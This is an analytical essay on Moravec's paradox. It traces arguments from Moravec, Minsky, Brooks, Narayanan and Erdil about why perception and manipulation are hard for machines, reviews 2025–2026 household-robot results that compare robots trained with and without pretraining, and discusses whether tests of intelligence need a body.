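*The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991) reports that by 1965 programs could prove geometry theorems, solve calculus problems and play good checkers. In the early 1970s, researchers at MIT and Stanford attached cameras and mechanical arms to their computers. The reasoning programs did about as well as first-year university students, but the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and often failed completely. When Moravec wrote this, two computers at Carnegie Mellon University ranked among the world's top 100 chess players, though someone had to type in the moves. A robot that could find and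 move ordinary chess pieces would have been complicated and unreliable.

Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert started building a block-stacking robot at MIT in the late 1960s. In *Easy Things Are Hard*, a section of his 1986 book *The Society of Mind*, Minsky recalls that everyday problems turned out much more complicated than the puzzles and games that adults consider hard. A child building a tower knows not to take a block from the bottom to put on the top. The robot needed ways to avoid this mistake, see the edges of blocks, recognise its own hand and check that each step had worked. People do all this so automatically that they call it common sense, and Minsky wrote that "we're least aware of what our minds do best."

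Rodney Brooks, who led MIT's mobile robot group, concluded that traditional AI researchers had started in the wrong place. They demonstrated sophisticated reasoning in very simple worlds and hoped it would carry over to complicated ones, whereas he began with simple behaviour in real offices and hoped to make it more sophisticated. *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (Brooks, 1990) proposes the "physical grounding hypothesis", that an intelligent system must learn about the world through sensors and act on it through motors.

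His group's robot Herbert took empty drink cans from people's desks without any central plan. One part of its program lined the robot up with a can, and another started the arm moving when it detected that the wheels had stopped. The hand closed when something broke a beam of light between its fingers. These parts exchanged no messages and reacted only to what their sensors detected. If someone handed Herbert a can, it took that one instead.

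Brooks thought it unfair to say that an elephant has no intelligence worth studying because it doesn't play chess. He also complained of "puzzlitis", the habit of demonstrating a system's generality by having it solve the most obscure problem in its field. Such problems seldom come up in practice, and a robot that can handle them is more complicated and so less reliable at everything else.

### Why people misjudge difficulty

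Moravec attributed the paradox to evolution. Our ancestors have depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has made large parts of the brain very good at both. Nearly everyone inherits these abilities, so we don't find them impressive. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and the brain is not well organised for it. It takes effort, and some people are much better at it than others. We therefore assume that reasoning is the harder task, but we may just be worse at it. In *Mind Children*, Moravec called reasoning "the thinnest veneer of human thought", which works only because much older, unconscious knowledge supports it.

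Brooks makes a similar argument from the timing of evolution. Vertebrates appeared about 550 million years ago, humans 2.5 million years ago and writing less than 5,000 years ago. Brooks infers that language and reasoning are fairly simple to add to an animal that can already move around and react to its surroundings.

But how long an ability took to evolve is only a rough guide to how hard it is to engineer. Flying insects appeared more than three billion years after the first cells, yet engineers built aeroplanes long before they built a robot that could fold a towel.

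Moravec also tried to measure the difficulty in computing power. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he begins with the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye. It checks a million points for edges and movement about ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each check, so matching the retina takes 100 × 1,000,000 × 10, or a billion instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the whole brain would take 100 trillion instructions a second. His 1988 estimate was 10 trillion. He had first scaled up by the number of neurons and later switched to volume, as he explains in *Robot Predictions Evolution*.

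Moravec based his estimate for chess on Deep Blue, which examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer needs about 16,000 instructions for each position, so it would have to run about 3 trillion instructions a second to match Deep Blue.

| Ability | Instructions per second |
|---|---|
| A person's step-by-step calculation | Less than 1 |
| The retina's detection of edges and movement | 1 billion |
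| Deep Blue's chess | 3 trillion |
| The whole brain | 100 trillion |

Matching people at arithmetic takes far less computing power than matching their sight, which explains why computers overtook people at arithmetic first. The figures are less helpful for chess, because Deep Blue used about 3,000 times as much computing power as the retina. They support the paradox only if the rest of seeing and moving takes far more power than the retina does. That is likely, since the retina performs only the first step of vision, but Moravec had no separate estimate for the rest. He thought his estimate of the brain's power was about right because Kasparov, who played nearly as well as Deep Blue, could plausibly apply a thirtieth of his brain's power to chess. Nobody has measured that fraction, so the comparison is weak evidence for his estimate.

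### From chess to clearing a table

Psychologists need test questions that some people get right and others get wrong. Clearing a table would be a poor test for adults, because nearly everyone can do it. Machines differ a great deal in how well they do it, so it could reveal a lot about them. A chess problem that separates brilliant people from average ones may separate machines only by how fast they search.

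Clearing a table takes more judgement than it seems. One has to tell a plate from a book, and realise that someone may be coming back for a half-full glass. A wet glass needs a firm grip, but too much force will break it. The leftovers may belong in the fridge or in the bin. None of this takes talent, but a robot can fail at any of it and can't undo its mistakes.

Moravec pictures human abilities as a landscape in which height represents how well evolution has prepared us. Arithmetic lies in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. He compares the progress of computers to a flood that covers the low ground first. In 1998, he expected it to cover the peaks within about fifty years.

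Go sits a little above chess in this landscape, because strong play depends on judging patterns that nobody could reduce to a formula. StarCraft is higher again, since players can't see everything and must act in real time. But StarCraft combines planning with speed, and much of what makes it hard for people is physical. A professional has to issue several accurate orders a second with a mouse and keyboard, which is trivial for a computer connected directly to the game. AlphaStar also received the units and their attributes as a list, so it did not have to recognise a tank on a screen. The interface therefore removed the parts of the game that would sit highest in the landscape, leaving a task that was still hard but much closer to chess than to housework.

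### The objection that the examples are selected

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argued in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (AI as Normal Technology, January 2026) that nobody has tested the paradox. A test would compare how hard each task in a sample is for people and for AI. The result would depend on the sample, and AI researchers mostly discuss tasks that interest them. Tic-tac-toe is easy for both people and machines, so nobody remarks on it. Predicting stock prices and deciphering lost scripts are hard for both, and few serious researchers work on them.

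Suppose there are 400 tasks, with 100 in each of four groups: easy for both people and machines, hard for both, easy only for people, and easy only for machines. Half of the tasks that are hard for people are also hard for machines, and so are half of the tasks that are easy for people, so human difficulty doesn't predict machine difficulty. Leaving out the 200 tasks that are easy for both or hard for both creates a perfect negative relationship, because every remaining task that is hard for people is easy for machines, and vice versa.

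A forum post, *Moravec's Paradox Comes From The Availability Heuristic*, makes much the same argument and attributes the apparent paradox to memory, since people recall surprising cases more easily than expected ones. It lists protein folding among the tasks that are hard for both people and computers. AlphaFold now predicts protein shapes far better than any person can, so protein folding now fits the paradox as a task that is hard for people but easier for computers.

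The objection succeeds against the popular version of the paradox, that whatever is hard for people is easy for AI. It is weaker against Moravec himself, who compared two particular kinds of ability and did not say that computers struggle with tic-tac-toe. Nor does the objection support using hard games as tests of intelligence, because even with all 400 tasks included, a task's difficulty for people does not predict its difficulty for machines. Inferring general intelligence from a win at a hard game requires the two kinds of difficulty to be closely related, and neither Moravec nor Narayanan thinks they are.

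Narayanan also denies that reasoning is easy for AI. The programs Moravec admired in the 1970s worked out how to stack blocks in a world with a few exact rules, but later systems like them failed on real problems, which require common sense. Narayanan suspects that abstract reasoning is not a separate skill that a machine could learn without the knowledge it depends on. Moravec had also said that human reasoning depends on such knowledge, so they differ mainly over whether a machine can do without it. A machine can when the rules are fixed and complete, as in chess. Legal argument and running a company are much less like chess, and Narayanan considers AI that could replace human experts in such fields an unsolved problem.

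### Evolution, data and feedback

In *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (2024), Ege Erdil, then at Epoch AI, accepts part of Moravec's explanation but points out that the age of an ability does not by itself make it hard for computers. Basic communication is very old, but computers exchange information far faster than people do. The ability must also have mattered a great deal for survival and reproduction over that time, as sight and movement have.

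Erdil then argues that genes can't contain a person's skills in detail. The human genome holds about 400 megabytes of information, while the connections in a brain could hold about 100 million megabytes, or 250,000 times as much. Genes can therefore only specify how the brain is built and how it learns, along with some basic instincts. In this view, evolution gave people extremely efficient ways of learning to see and move. Machines learn these skills less efficiently, so they need much more data to reach the same level.

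This account also explains why old abilities look easy. We judge how hard a task is by how much better the best people are at it than the typical person. One mathematician may be ten times as productive as another, but almost everyone can walk across a room, because natural selection removed most of the differences in that ability long ago. Erdil concludes that the larger the gap between the best people and typical people with equal practice, the sooner AI is likely to master the task. A large gap also makes a game worth watching, so if Erdil is right, the games that produce great champions should be among the first tasks that machines master.

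In December 2024 Erdil expected AI to automate much of mathematics and software engineering before the work of plumbers, car mechanics and surgeons. Two years later, AI has helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis and no robot can do a plumber's job. This counts against Narayanan's claim that Moravec's paradox can't be used to predict anything, though other explanations would have led to the same forecast.

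One explanation is a shortage of data. *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), by Physical Intelligence, a company that develops AI for robots, notes that the web is full of text about mathematics but has no detailed instructions for moving one's arm while scrubbing a greasy pan. Everyone already knows how to do this, and nobody could put it into words anyway. Another explanation is the lack of clear feedback. A chess program can play millions of games and learn immediately who won, but Narayanan says no one can mark millions of legal arguments quickly and accurately. He adds that AI can't quickly become superhuman at medicine if the medical knowledge it needs doesn't exist yet. Robin Hanson raised a similar point in Hanson and Moravec (1998), an exchange about Moravec's paper. If a shortage of knowledge limits a field, there is no reason to expect AI's ability in it to keep pace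 with computing power.

To choose between these explanations, we need tasks for which their predictions differ. Animals have been finding their way around for hundreds of millions of years, so Moravec's account implies that navigation should be one of the last abilities machines acquire. But in *Where Autonomy Works*, a review of robots for Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) found that navigation was the most mature ability. Robots already deliver food in several cities and inspect underwater pipes. Rivière and Denain attribute this to the fact that navigation tolerates small errors and practice in simulation carries over well. A robot can be ten centimetres off course when it crosses a room, but not when it reaches for a glass. This favours the practical explanations over the evolutionary one, although wheels and propellers also let robots avoid much of what makes walking difficult.

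People cited computer vision as an example of Moravec's paradox until programs improved dramatically around 2012. Narayanan takes this as a warning against assuming that robotics will stay hard. But he also says that researchers had most of the ideas by the 1980s and were waiting for suitable chips, which supports Moravec's view that computing power was holding AI back.

But computing power was not enough for robots. In 1991 Moravec predicted that robots running at a billion operations a second would clean bathrooms and cook gourmet meals from fresh ingredients between 2000 and 2010. Computers became fast enough, but the robots did not arrive. *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), a critique in John McCarthy's files, had warned that existing ideas might not produce human-level vision even with a billion times the processing power. Erdil estimates that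 a single H100, a widely used AI chip, now has about as much raw processing power as a brain.

The explanations for Moravec's paradox are fairly compatible. Evolution is probably why people need so little practice at everyday physical tasks, and scarce data and unclear feedback are why machines have had trouble learning them. StarCraft presented neither obstacle, since AlphaStar had human games to copy, a simulator and a clear result for each game. Each explanation implies that StarCraft should be easier for a machine than housework, and none of them requires the winner to have general intelligence.

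### What robots can do in people's homes

If data is the main obstacle, robots should improve sharply with more of it. Several companies tested this in 2025 and 2026 by comparing robots with and without pretraining, which is training on many activities before a robot learns a particular task.

In December 2025 Physical Intelligence tried the "Robot Olympics", a set of chores proposed by Benjie Holson that included turning a sock inside out, making a peanut butter sandwich, using a key and washing a greasy pan. With less than nine hours of examples for most chores, its robots succeeded 52% of the time. A version without the robot pretraining never succeeded. Since Holson is not part of the company, it could not pick the chores its robots did best. But the company had trained the robots on each chore, and the test did not measure how well they coped with unfamiliar homes.

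Two months later, Rivière and Denain judged that robots had shown most of the skills needed to fold laundry and tidy a bedroom, at least in controlled conditions. Cleaning a kitchen, watering plants and taking out the trash were further off. Cooking was still at an early research stage, and apart from specialised machines, no robot had made pasta or a salad. Robots did best when the items were all alike. A robot from the company DYNA folded more than 200,000 towels for businesses in three months, and 99% were acceptable. Physical Intelligence's robots succeeded 95% of the time with T-shirts and shorts, but 75% of the time with harder items such as jeans. Rivière and Denain thought the main obstacle was getting robots to handle new objects and places, which most demonstrations did not test.

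By July there was much better evidence on transfer. Humanoid.guide reports that a robot from the company Sunday folded nine types of garment in homes it had never been in, with a success rate of 99.1% and a typical time of two minutes and 13 seconds per item. Sunday also measured how the amount of pretraining affected folding, with 50 trials behind each figure:

| Share of pretraining data used | Success in familiar settings | Success in unfamiliar settings |
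|---|---|---|
| 0% | 96% | 14% |
| 12% | 100% | 90% |
| 25% | 100% | 92% |
| 50% | 100% | 96% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

In familiar settings, the robot with no pretraining performed almost as well as the best one. It had learned something much narrower, but this became clear only when the setting changed. Similarly, a StarCraft rating doesn't show whether a program's skill is narrow if the program earned it in the game it trained on.

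Figure, another robotics company, ran a harder test in September. According to *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026), Figure's humanoid robots tried to tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds in 30 unfamiliar homes, and completed 56% of the trials. The same system without pretraining on recordings of human behaviour completed 9%. 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026), a Chinese report, counts 237 successes in 420 trials. It adds that Figure's previous model had reached the same success rate in only one location, after training on data from that location.

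The robots had learned these three chores elsewhere, so the test was whether they could do them with new furniture and objects. 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”* explains that a robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys to pass Figure's tidying task, and failed if a person stepped in even once for safety. A robot with a 96% chance of dealing with each of 14 toys would clear them all only 0.96^14, or 56%, of the time. The individual movements may therefore have been much more reliable than the headline figure. Still, if each chore succeeded 56% of the time and the results were independent, all three would get done on only about 18% of days.

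Other results support the same conclusion. The Robot Report describes a model from the company Generalist that averages 99% on the tasks it was trained for, compared with 64% for its predecessor and 19% without pretraining. On RoboCasa365, a set of 365 simulated household tasks, *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* reports a success rate of 57.6%, up from a previous best of 46.6%.

The gap is therefore closing quickly for chores that robots have practised, including in homes they have never entered. The comparisons with and without pretraining are strong evidence that a shortage of data was a large part of the problem. There is much less evidence that a robot can learn a new chore after being shown it once or twice, as a person can. *Can a humanoid robot clean your house?* (Frandino, 2026) reports that a San Francisco company now sends humanoid robots to clean people's homes. But experts in CBS News' *Are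 humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen*, published in August, expected wider adoption to take years. AI can now do mathematics that the best mathematicians had failed to do for over a century, but the best household robots are still less dependable at chores than a teenager.

### Whether an intelligence test needs a body

One response is to include physical and everyday tasks in any test of general intelligence. If most of human ability lies in perception, movement and common sense, a test that leaves them out covers only Moravec's "thinnest veneer". Testing in real homes also helps to address Chollet's objection that systems can succeed at games through unlimited practice. Such practice is harder to arrange for homes, because no developer can simulate every kitchen exactly.

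Brooks's hypothesis goes further and makes sensors and motors necessary for any intelligence. Language models are strong evidence against this. They learned mostly from text, the kind of ungrounded symbols that Brooks thought inadequate, yet they can prove theorems and write software. A defender of Brooks could reply that people with bodies wrote the text, so the models inherited what those people had learned from the physical world. If so, a system can still acquire such knowledge without a body of its own.

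The opposing view is that bodily skill is separate from intelligence. Stephen Hawking continued to do physics when he could hardly move, and nobody thought him less intelligent for being unable to clear a table. Children whom a muscle-wasting disease has always prevented from walking can still grow up with normal intelligence. Some robot failures also have physical causes that are unrelated to intelligence. Physical Intelligence's robot could not turn a dress shirt the right way out because its gripper was too wide for the sleeve, which a better program would not have fixed.

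This is a good reason not to count muscles or grippers as intelligence, but it doesn't justify leaving out everyday tasks altogether. A paralysed person can look at a table and tell a helper which glass to leave and what will spill if they pull the cloth. That takes perception and judgement, which are much of what makes the task hard for a robot. A tester could separate these abilities from movement by having the AI instruct a human helper, or by having a person control the robot remotely. If the person can clear the table with the same arms and cameras and the robot's own program can't, the robot's body isn't the cause of the failure.

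People who think everyday tasks are essential will see StarCraft as too narrow a test, however well a program plays. Making AlphaStar look at a monitor and move a mouse with mechanical fingers would not broaden the test much, because game designers make units easy to recognise and a mouse works the same way every time. A win would not show whether the program could handle a wet glass or work in an unfamiliar kitchen. It could support the method claim if the same kind of training also worked for robots, but household robots have improved mainly through broad pretraining, which AlphaStar's networks did not have.

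If bodily skill is separate from intelligence, StarCraft has the opposite fault, because it rewards quick hands. A paralysed strategist who gave brilliant orders by voice would lose to a mediocre player with fast hands. On this view, a fair match would slow the game down or limit both sides to the same number of orders, as DeepMind partly did in 2019. Slow thinking is harder to allow for, because dividing attention quickly between a battle and an economy is a mental ability. Pausing the game for a language model would therefore remove part of what StarCraft tests, along with the advantage of quick hands.
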